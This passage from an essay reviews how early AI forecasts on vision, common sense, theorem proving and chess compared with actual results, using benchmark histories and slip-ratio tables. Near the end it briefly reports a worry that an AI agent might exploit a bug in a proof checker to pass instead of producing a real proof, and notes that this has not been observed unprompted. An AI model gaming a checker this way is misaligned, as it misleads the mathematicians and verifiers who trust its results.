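AlexNet has eight layers and about 60 million adjustable numbers. The first layer compares small patches of the picture with a set of simple patterns, and each later layer combines the results of the one before. The last layer scores each of the 1,000 categories. During training, the program compares its scores with the correct label and changes all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors, which are video-game chips that do many simple calculations at once.

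Like the MIT programs, the network goes from small features to whole objects, but nobody had to design its stages separately. Training uses the error in the final answer to adjust every layer, so the early layers learn to produce features that the later ones can use. Similar networks had been reading handwritten digits since the late 1980s, which suggests that the main things missing were labelled pictures and computing power. According to the textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision*, the deep learning revolution of 2012 supplied the tools to build working versions of many of the field's original ideas.

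### The "human-level" result of 2015

In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 percent on the ImageNet test, below a published human error rate of 5.1 percent. The human rate came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who had practised less, got 12 percent wrong on a smaller sample.

The test also favours machines because more than a hundred of its 1,000 categories are breeds of dog, which most people have never learned to tell apart. A person can see perfectly well and still make many mistakes on it. Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

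The test also didn't measure how well programs recognize objects from unusual views. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unexpected places and positions, such as a chair lying on its back. Leading programs scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Apparently they had learned a lot about how people usually photograph objects, as well as what the objects look like.

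### What vision systems still get wrong

Today's general-purpose AI models can describe a cluttered desk in ordinary sentences, which is more than Papert asked for, but some of their mistakes are very unlike human ones. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count the stripes or other features. The models were right only 17 percent of the time on average, and often gave the number for the unaltered version. Newer models may do better. Minsky and Papert had thought the key to vision was combining what one sees with what one knows, but these models relied so much on prior knowledge that they miscounted what was in the picture.

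Driverless cars are a stricter test because nobody checks each judgement before the car acts on it. In October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. Besides cameras, the cars use radar, laser range-finders and detailed maps, and remote staff can give guidance when a situation is unclear.

Waymo's recalls show how hard it is to separate vision from other abilities. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. An earlier recall came after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. The cars had detected the pickup, so better object recognition alone would not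 have prevented the collisions.

### Dates for the memo and for vision as a whole

The forecast date for the memo's narrow goals is 1966. The memo contains no forecast for solving vision in the broad sense, so we can't calculate a slip ratio for that goal.

| What counts as done | Year | Years after the memo |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's machine recognises blocks of various sizes and shapes | 1968 | 2 |
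| A robot identifies a few plain parts, some of them curved | by 1973 | 7 at most |
| Programs name many everyday objects in ordinary photographs | 2012 | 46 |
| A program beats a practised person's score on ImageNet | 2015 | 49 |
| The public can ride in driverless cars in one mapped area | 2020 | 54 |
| People can rely on machine vision in any ordinary setting | not by December 2026 | more than 60 |

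The best available date for when machines passed a test of vision in the broad sense is 2015, although the test, ImageNet, covers only naming objects. The date when machine vision became reliable enough to use depends on the setting. Riders in Phoenix could rely on driverless cars from 2020, but those cars worked only in areas with maps and support staff, so they don't show that vision in general was reliable by then.

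Short forecasts inflate slip ratios, and the memo's deadlines were so short that its ratios are almost meaningless. Papert allowed 24 days for the July goal, but the part about bricks alone took about 21 months, a ratio of more than 25. He allowed eight weeks for cups and tools, and they took 46 years, a ratio of about 300.

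## When did machines acquire common sense, if they have?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people assume others have, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, and the ability to draw obvious conclusions from it. John McCarthy proposed a program with common sense in 1958, and in 1985 another group planned to build the necessary store of knowledge in about ten years. In 2019 a language model scored within a few points of people on a test that seemed to require common sense. The test's designers later concluded that it did not measure common sense, and people still disagree about whether machines have it.

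### The advice taker

In December 1958, McCarthy presented *Programs with Common Sense*, which proposed the advice taker, a program that people could improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. He said that a program has common sense if it automatically works out a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows.

In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has facts in the form at(car, home), meaning the car is at home. It also has the facts that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. It then reasons roughly as follows.

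1. The desk and the car are both at home, so the person can walk from the desk to the car.
2. The home and the airport are both in the county, so a person who is at the car can drive to the airport.
3. Walking to the car leaves the person where the drive can begin, so the two actions form a plan that ends at the airport.
4. The person wants to be at the airport, so the program issues the plan's first instruction, which is to walk to the car.

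The argument needs 17 premises. McCarthy required the program to use general rules to derive the fact that one can drive from this home to this airport, rather than start with it. A county with a hundred known places would require thousands of such facts, and nobody remembers them all.

The program also had to pick the 17 premises out of everything else in its memory. McCarthy suggested filing facts under the goals they help with, but left the details for another paper. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel thought this was the decisive difficulty, and doubted that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those that matter for a problem and those that don't. He also pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper and that the example ignored the time of the flight. Soon afterwards, he argued that translation also needs knowledge of the world.

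McCarthy replied that he had simplified the example on purpose. He thought the simple version already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved them they could easily make the model more complex, but he gave no date.

### Cyc and its ten-year plan

Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research company in Austin, Texas. Its aim was to fix a weakness of expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to problems in one field. They often worked well within that field but failed on anything their builders had not foreseen. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) proposed giving such programs a large store of general knowledge to fall back on, most of which people would enter by hand.

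Having a computer learn by reading would have been less work, but Lenat and colleagues thought a program needed a lot of knowledge before it could learn much more. A talk at Yale, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, joked that this kind of language understanding had been ten years away since research on it began.

The team worked through encyclopedia articles, entering the facts in each one and then the facts its writer had assumed every reader would know. Even short texts could require a surprising number of these assumed facts. To follow "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," a reader has to know that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about the death. To infer that he heard, the reader has to know that news of famous people travels, especially to their old enemies. To explain why anyone would pass the news on, the team ended up entering an outline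 of human motives, including curiosity and self-importance.

The 1985 paper contains unusually specific forecasts.

- **Time:** The team would build the knowledge base "over the coming decade", which means by about 1995.
- **Labour:** A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, the work would take 30,000 working days, or about 150 person-years at 200 days a year.
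- **Diminishing effort:** In autumn 1985 each new article required dozens of new commonsense concepts. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles it would need only one new concept for every ten articles.

The schedule had not changed by the halfway point. *CYC*, a progress report (Lenat and Guha, 1990), included an argument for how the project might conclude within five years.

The Cyc project did not conclude in 1995. Its knowledge base held about 1 million assertions in 1994 and 24.5 million in 2017, when staff were still adding to it. An essay on neonvagabond.xyz puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The person-years are about 13 times the 1985 estimate, although that estimate covered only the encyclopedia, not the whole project. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos later called Cyc a catastrophic failure. The plan's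 main promise was that programs connected to the knowledge base would stop failing on unforeseen problems. The team entered a vast amount of knowledge, but Cyc never gave AI programs in general that ability.

### A test made of pronouns

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that a machine could take without holding a conversation. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Each question comes from a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. The best-known pair is:

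- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second to the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so grammar alone doesn't show which one is meant. A reader seems to need to know that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container too small.

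Levesque's rules excluded pairs that a program could solve by easier means. They ruled out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out one about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picked the nearest noun would average 50 percent. People usually scored above 90 percent.

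Some researchers doubted the test from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reprints a 2011 email in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Also in 2011, the language-processing researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the challenge.

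The only contest took place in 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Good sentence pairs had proved slow to write, so the first round used 60 pronoun questions, mostly from published books and articles. Only systems that did well would go on to the paired sentences. Contestants had to score at least 90 percent in both rounds and come within 5 points of human scores. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz reported these first-round scores in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*.

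| Entry | Score | Score after organisers fixed a punctuation problem in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu, second system | 48% | 58% |
| Quan Liu, third system | 45% | 58% |
| Quan Liu, first system | 47% | 48% |
| Nicos Isaak | 48% | – |
| Patrick Dhondt | 45% | – |
| Denis Robert | 32% | – |

No entrant qualified for the second round of the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people had given the intended answer 91 percent of the time on the larger pool from which the questions came.

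Most of the entries apart from Liu's relied on stored knowledge, as Cyc did, and their builders had supplied only the facts needed for the published examples. A later program by Sharma shows why this approach struggled. It correctly answered 84 percent of a standard set of Winograd questions when people prepared the sentences and looked up the background facts, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences. The reasoning worked fairly well, so most of the difficulty lay in the preparation, much as Bar-Hillel had expected.

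### How language models passed it

A language model can estimate how likely any piece of text is. To answer the trophy question, a program can write the sentence twice, once with "the trophy is too large" and once with "the suitcase is too large", and choose the version the model rates more likely. Nobody has to enter a rule about containers. Later programs used models with extra training on thousands of similar pronoun questions.

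Scores on the standard set of 273 questions rose from little better than guessing to about the human level in under two years.

| Year | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language models | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a larger model from Google, with extra training | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with extra training | 90.1% |
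| 2020 | GPT-3, from OpenAI, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1 percent on 143 of the same questions, so the November 2019 result would have met the contest's pass mark. By then the prize was no longer offered, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted the contest. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, led the work behind the May 2019 score, as Hovy had predicted.

The 273 questions had been on the web for years, though. OpenAI found 132 Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training text, in a different format from the test, but GPT-3 was only slightly less accurate on the questions that were not in that text. On a set of unpublished questions, which gave a stricter comparison, the best system of June 2019 scored 89 percent and people scored about 96 percent.

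Researchers also found that 37 of the 273 questions were easier than they looked, because they could be answered from word associations, which Levesque's rule forbade. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A model can pick the roof because people often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. Existing models scored considerably lower when Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for such clues, lenient scoring and what the models had picked up in training.

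### What the designers concluded

Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped create or run the challenge, accept that machines have largely overcome the test as originally formulated. They judge that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning.

"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", co-written by designers of the test, argues that the test rested on two mistaken assumptions. The first was that machines would need common sense to work out which noun a pronoun referred to, because people use it to do so. The second was that a system with the knowledge to answer the test's questions would know much more. But a few hundred sentences could cover only a small part of everyday life. For instance, only one schema involved reasoning about what someone knows about another person's beliefs, and the set hardly touched on crafts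 or farming. Models that chose the right noun often could not identify the correct explanation for it.

A sceptic could reply that the designers changed their standard after a machine had met it. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked some of them whether success on the challenge would by itself convince them that a system was intelligent. A written answer at the time would have made the 2019 result much easier to interpret. The evidence in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that AI still lacked common sense was also largely a list of errors by systems that are now several generations old. The paper's criticism of the test holds up better because it does not depend on how good the models are.

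A proxy test can generally settle a question only if people agree beforehand on what a pass would mean. Translation and ImageNet had similar problems, but in those cases people mostly disputed how well the machines performed. With common sense, people could agree on the score and still disagree about whether the test measured the right ability.

### Harder tests with the same trouble

WinoGrande, released in 2019, was meant to repair the challenge. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and an algorithm removed those that simple classifiers could answer from statistical clues, leaving 12,282 questions. The best model at first scored 79 percent, against 94 percent for people, but another reached 91 percent by 2021. Models not specialised for the task scored lower. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 87.5 percent for GPT-4 and 80.2 percent for the largest Llama 2 model.

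Kocijan and colleagues found many of the questions faulty. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the test-taker must decide which of the two were square. The filtering also removed one question from many of the pairs, so 56 percent of the remaining questions had no partner to cancel out accidental clues.

Tests in other formats have similar faults. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an audit in which models often chose the same answer even after the auditors replaced the text with irrelevant material. Tests also become too easy sooner than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now reach the top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years.

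### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that models have caught up with people comes from SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers them five times. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 percent by November 2025. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable as the top model at 81.9 percent, slightly below people. Tabbit, a software vendor, reports a leaderboard score of 86.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Nine people are too few to establish the human average to within three points, so that score is better described as a tie with people than a win.

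Other tests are less favourable. In *BrainBench* (March 2026), the best of eight models got 80.3 percent on 100 brainteasers that the paper considers trivially easy for people. It attributes the errors to rules of thumb that usually work but fail in the situation described. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) found that models trained to reason step by step were almost perfect when everyday reasoning agreed with textbook logic, and much worse when it did not. For example, a parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can have ice cream" normally also means that the child can't have ice cream if the room stays untidy, but in formal logic the sentence doesn't imply this.

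The most detailed recent measurement is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 very easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter measure that requires consistent success over repeated tries and small variations of a task. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4 percent, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Occasional errors would produce a gap of this kind. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time (0.97^4).

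This is weaker evidence about common sense than it appears. Only 16 of the 544 tasks are in the commonsense and physical reasoning category, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept a task only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so models fail more often on this set than on easy questions in general. The results are better evidence about reliability. Each of the top five models solved every family of related tasks at least once in four tries, so they were able to do these tasks but did not do them consistently.

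### Which dates are in dispute

The forecast date is 1985, when Lenat and colleagues allowed roughly ten years. McCarthy's proposal is older but came without a date.

| What counts as done | Year | Years after the forecast | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 90% on the standard Winograd questions | 2019 | 34 | 34/10 = 3.4 |
| A model matches the average person on SimpleBench | 2026 | 41 | 41/10 = 4.1 |
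| People can rely on machine common sense without checking | not by December 2026 | more than 41 | more than 4.1 |

The test date is in dispute. The year 2019 fits the definition best, because researchers had chosen the Winograd test and its pass mark before any machine came close. Someone who agrees with Kocijan and colleagues that the test was inadequate would choose 2026 or say there is no test date yet. The use date is less disputed, because even the best models still make occasional mistakes on tasks most people find easy, and in unattended work nobody would be there to catch them.

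The slip ratios also rest on a generous reading of the 1985 forecast. Lenat and colleagues predicted how long it would take to build a store of hand-entered knowledge, but the models that passed the tests learned from ordinary text.

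## How did the forecasts for theorem proving and chess turn out?

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the reigning chess champion in 1997, 40 years after the forecast. The theorem took between 39 and 69 years, depending on how important it has to be to count.

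### Four predictions for 1967

Simon was speaking at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the speech with his colleague Allen Newell. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
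2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

In the speech, Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a known method of calculation, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, which need judgment. He thought computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but are not guaranteed to. He admitted there were few examples so far. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), one machine played a fair game of checkers, several could play rudimentary chess, and a computer in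 Illinois was composing music.

Some people found the forecasts ridiculous at the time. The mathematician Richard Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, advised forecasters, "Never make negative predictions." A chess expert quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed after reading about the chess program behind the forecast, knowing too much about chess to believe it.

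The last two predictions are hard to score. Computers were composing music before 1967, but nobody had specified which critics had to accept it for the prediction to count. Computer models of thinking became common in some branches of psychology, though most psychological theories never took that form.

### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

Simon's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program he had developed with Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems about "not", "or" and "if … then" from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

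The program had five axioms, which it accepted without proof, and could also use theorems earlier in the book. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove:

1. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the target if one replaced its letters or rewrote a term using a definition.
2. If it found none, it looked for a known statement "if A then B" in which B matched the target. Proving A would then be enough, so A became a new target.
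3. If the target was itself of the form "if A then C", the program looked for a known "if A then B" and made "if B then C" the new target. It could also work from the other end.

One early theorem is that if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*. The program could prove this with the first method alone. One axiom is "if A or A, then A", and replacing A with not-*p* gives "if not-*p* or not-*p*, then not-*p*". *Principia* defines "*p* implies *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", so the program could rewrite "not-*p* or not-*p*" as "*p* implies not-*p*", which gives the theorem.

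The program first checked whether two statements had a similar structure, and skipped the detailed comparison if they did not. This sometimes made it miss a proof, but it avoided a huge amount of useless work.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the published one, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the developers wrote this up with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was apparently unwilling to publish a paper co-written by a machine.

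They were understandably encouraged. People regard finding a proof as creative work, and a machine had done it within about a year of the project's start. The approach, working back from a goal and using rules of thumb to choose what to try, did not seem specific to logic. Chess looked like a natural and important next step. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a history of the field according to which the first researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour.

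The Logic Theorist's theorems came from a very easy part of mathematics, where anyone can test a statement by listing every combination of true and false for its letters. Theorem 2.85 has three letters, so there are only 2^3 = 8 combinations. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a systematic procedure instead of rules of thumb, and it proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in under three minutes of computing. Most of mathematics has no such procedure, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936. The Logic Theorist's record was therefore weak evidence about whether programs could prove important new theorems, much as the Georgetown sentences were weak evidence about whether they could translate a book.

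### Combinatorial explosion

The number of possible proof attempts multiplies with every step. If a program can do ten different things at each step, there are 10 × 10 = 100 two-step attempts and 10^5 = 100,000 five-step attempts. This growth is called combinatorial explosion, and it soon produces more attempts than any computer can search.

Suppose a computer can test a million attempts a second, far more than any machine of 1957 could. Suppose also that a good rule of thumb leaves only two of the ten options worth trying. The time needed to test every attempt of a given length is then:

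| Steps in the proof | Ten options at each step | Two options at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | almost nothing |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 1 second |
| 40 | longer than the age of the universe | 13 days |
| 60 | longer than the age of the universe | 37,000 years |

The rule of thumb makes a 20-step proof easy, but a 60-step proof is still out of reach. A computer a thousand times faster would add only about ten steps, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000. A researcher who had just watched the 20-step proof succeed might expect longer proofs too soon, because success on short proofs is weak evidence about long ones unless the rules of thumb keep improving.

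In his memoir *Allen Newell* (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), Simon writes that after the Logic Theorist and the chess program, Newell increasingly worked on the limitations and inflexibility that kept such programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

### Chess and Deep Blue

The number of possibilities also explodes in chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead 12 turns, six for each side, means considering 35^12 positions, or about 3.4 billion billion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, could examine around 200 million positions a second, so this search would have taken it more than 500 years.

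The solution was a shortcut called alpha–beta pruning. If a program finds that one of its moves would lose the queen to a particular reply, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. A program that always considered the best moves first would need to examine only about 2 × 35^6 (3.7 billion) positions to look 12 turns ahead, which would take Deep Blue about 18 seconds. Real programs do not order their moves perfectly, but Deep Blue had around three minutes per move.

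Deep Blue scored the position at the end of a line of play by adding up features such as the safety of the king and the pieces on each side. Its engineers and the grandmasters who advised them had chosen and weighted many of these features and prepared opening moves. Kasparov won the first match, against an earlier version, in 1996. Deep Blue won the second in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. That was 40 years after Simon forecast a win within 10, so the slip ratio is 40/10 = 4.0. No computer has held the title because the championship is only open to people, but Simon's forecast had allowed for that.

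People who had expected chess to reveal the core of intelligence learned little from Deep Blue's win. Simon and Newell's chess program had examined only a few moves, selected for reasons a person might give. Deep Blue won mainly by examining far more positions than a person can, on much faster hardware than Simon and Newell had. All its knowledge was about chess, so it could not have played even checkers without new programming.

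The search method was more general than the chess knowledge, but it needs a problem like chess, where the rules define every legal move, both players can see the whole board, and everyone agrees on who has won. A translator deciding what "pen" means has no list of legal moves and no score at the end. Someone has to put a problem into a searchable form before a program can search it, and nobody knew how to do that for most of the problems that Simon called ill-structured.

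Two decades later, in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero took a more general approach. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned to evaluate positions in each by playing against itself. It still needed exact rules and a clear winner.

Chess programs came into practical use soon after Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue was a one-off machine, but in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Players have since relied on such programs to identify mistaken moves.

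### From the four-colour theorem to the olympiad

The four-colour theorem was the first famous theorem whose proof needed a computer. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and people had been trying to prove it since the 1850s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to fewer than 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in any map that needs a fifth colour. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that none of them could occur in the smallest such map. *Proof of concept* (Aron, 2015) describes the computer's job as checking. Appel and Haken had supplied the strategy, so the computer did not discover a proof in Simon's sense.

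The Robbins conjecture is closer to what Simon had in mind. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to imply all the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say only that the order and grouping of a series of "or"s makes no difference. The third is

not(not(*x* or *y*) or not(*x* or not *y*)) = *x*

Several good mathematicians, including the logician Alfred Tarski, tried and failed to answer the question. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the answer is yes. It combined known equations to derive new ones, simplified them, and discarded those that were too long. The successful run took about eight days.

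People had made the problem easier for EQP. Steve Winker had proved that a much simpler equation would imply the rest, and McCune chose the limits that kept the search manageable. But no one had planned the proof, and EQP found every step.

Solving the Robbins problem didn't lead to a wave of similar discoveries. *Automated theorem proving*, a note in Stephen Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, concludes that no automated prover had achieved widespread success in mathematics. The Robbins problem had short equations and simple rules for combining them, whereas most research uses a large body of definitions and earlier results, which would have given an automated prover far too many options at each step.

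Neural networks could learn which options were promising. In 2024 Google DeepMind combined a network that suggested steps with a program that checked them. Its systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. That was enough for a silver medal, although people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In July 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

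At the olympiad, people supplied the problems and the machines wrote complete proofs without help. But the organisers already had solutions to all six problems, so none of the theorems was new. The olympiad is a good test of whether a machine can match very talented students, but it doesn't test Simon's forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.

### The open problems of 2026

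Machines began to solve famous open problems once they could check their own work. Lean, software introduced in 2013, verifies proofs written as computer code in very small steps. Researchers had made little use of it because experts took a long time to write such code. AI systems were also bad at writing it until recently. The code that Meta published in May 2026 for the contents of 26 textbooks turned out to be full of errors. But in September a group of Anthropic's AI agents rewrote Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as about 13 million lines of correct Lean code. This took them 11 days, and by November the same job took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

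In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and on 6 October it announced hundreds of other results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that hardly anyone noticed, because on the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

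In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the zeta function, apart from some easily understood cases, equals zero only at points whose real part is exactly ½. This would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for numbers up to *N* never grows much faster than √*N*.

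Three months earlier, AI had seemed unlikely to solve the problem soon. In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, though it found a related result about primes that it hadn't been asked for. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week before. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker statement, and human experts had by then worked through that proof.

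*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work on the full hypothesis. Alpöge says he was already trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. An older proof of a similar theorem depends on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating this with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain has √*X* links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected that line of the argument to astonish other mathematicians.

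The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. This is hard to settle because nobody has run the experiment without Alpöge. Alpöge's own timeline covers less than six weeks, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November. In both accounts, he chose the direction. But Alpöge says Claude also supplied central ideas, which is much more than the computer did for Appel and Haken.

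People could know the proof was correct without reading it. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages before he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the exact statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved that statement and not a subtly different one.

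They then ran several independent checkers on the proof. One checked all of it in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Another, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Breitner, who developed con-leche, writes that some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of writing a real proof (2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being told to.

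Forecasters on Metaculus made the opposite mistake from Simon and expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too late. In July 2026 their forecast was for the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was still 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many participants rarely update their entries, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than the site showed. Taken literally, the July forecast was for a wait of more than 13 years, and the proof took about four months, a slip ratio of roughly 0.03.

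### Thirty-nine years or sixty-nine

The forecast date is 1957, and the forecast allowed ten years.

| What counts as done | Year | Years after the forecast | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer checks the cases in a famous proof that people planned | 1976 | 19 | 19/10 = 1.9 |
| A program finds the proof of an open conjecture | 1996 | 39 | 39/10 = 3.9 |
| Language models win gold at the olympiad | 2025 | 68 | 68/10 = 6.8 |
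| AI and a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | 69 | 69/10 = 6.9 |

The choice of year is mostly between 1996 and 2026, and it depends on what counts as "important". The Robbins conjecture had been open for about 60 years and EQP's proof was new, so someone who counts any well-known open question would choose 1996. But few mathematicians outside logic and algebra needed the answer, whereas nobody doubts the importance of the Riemann hypothesis, the subject of the 2026 work. Someone who objects that Alpöge steered that work could instead use the result Claude produced without being asked in August 2026, which gives the same year.

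Those 30 years make a large difference, because the same prediction gives a slip ratio of either 3.9 or 6.9. If a researcher today forecast that a problem would take five years, the first ratio would turn that into about 20 years and the second into about 35.

In an email exchange the year after Deep Blue's victory, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. Machines had by then beaten the chess champion and proved a new theorem, as he had predicted, but each feat had taken about four times as long as he had allowed.

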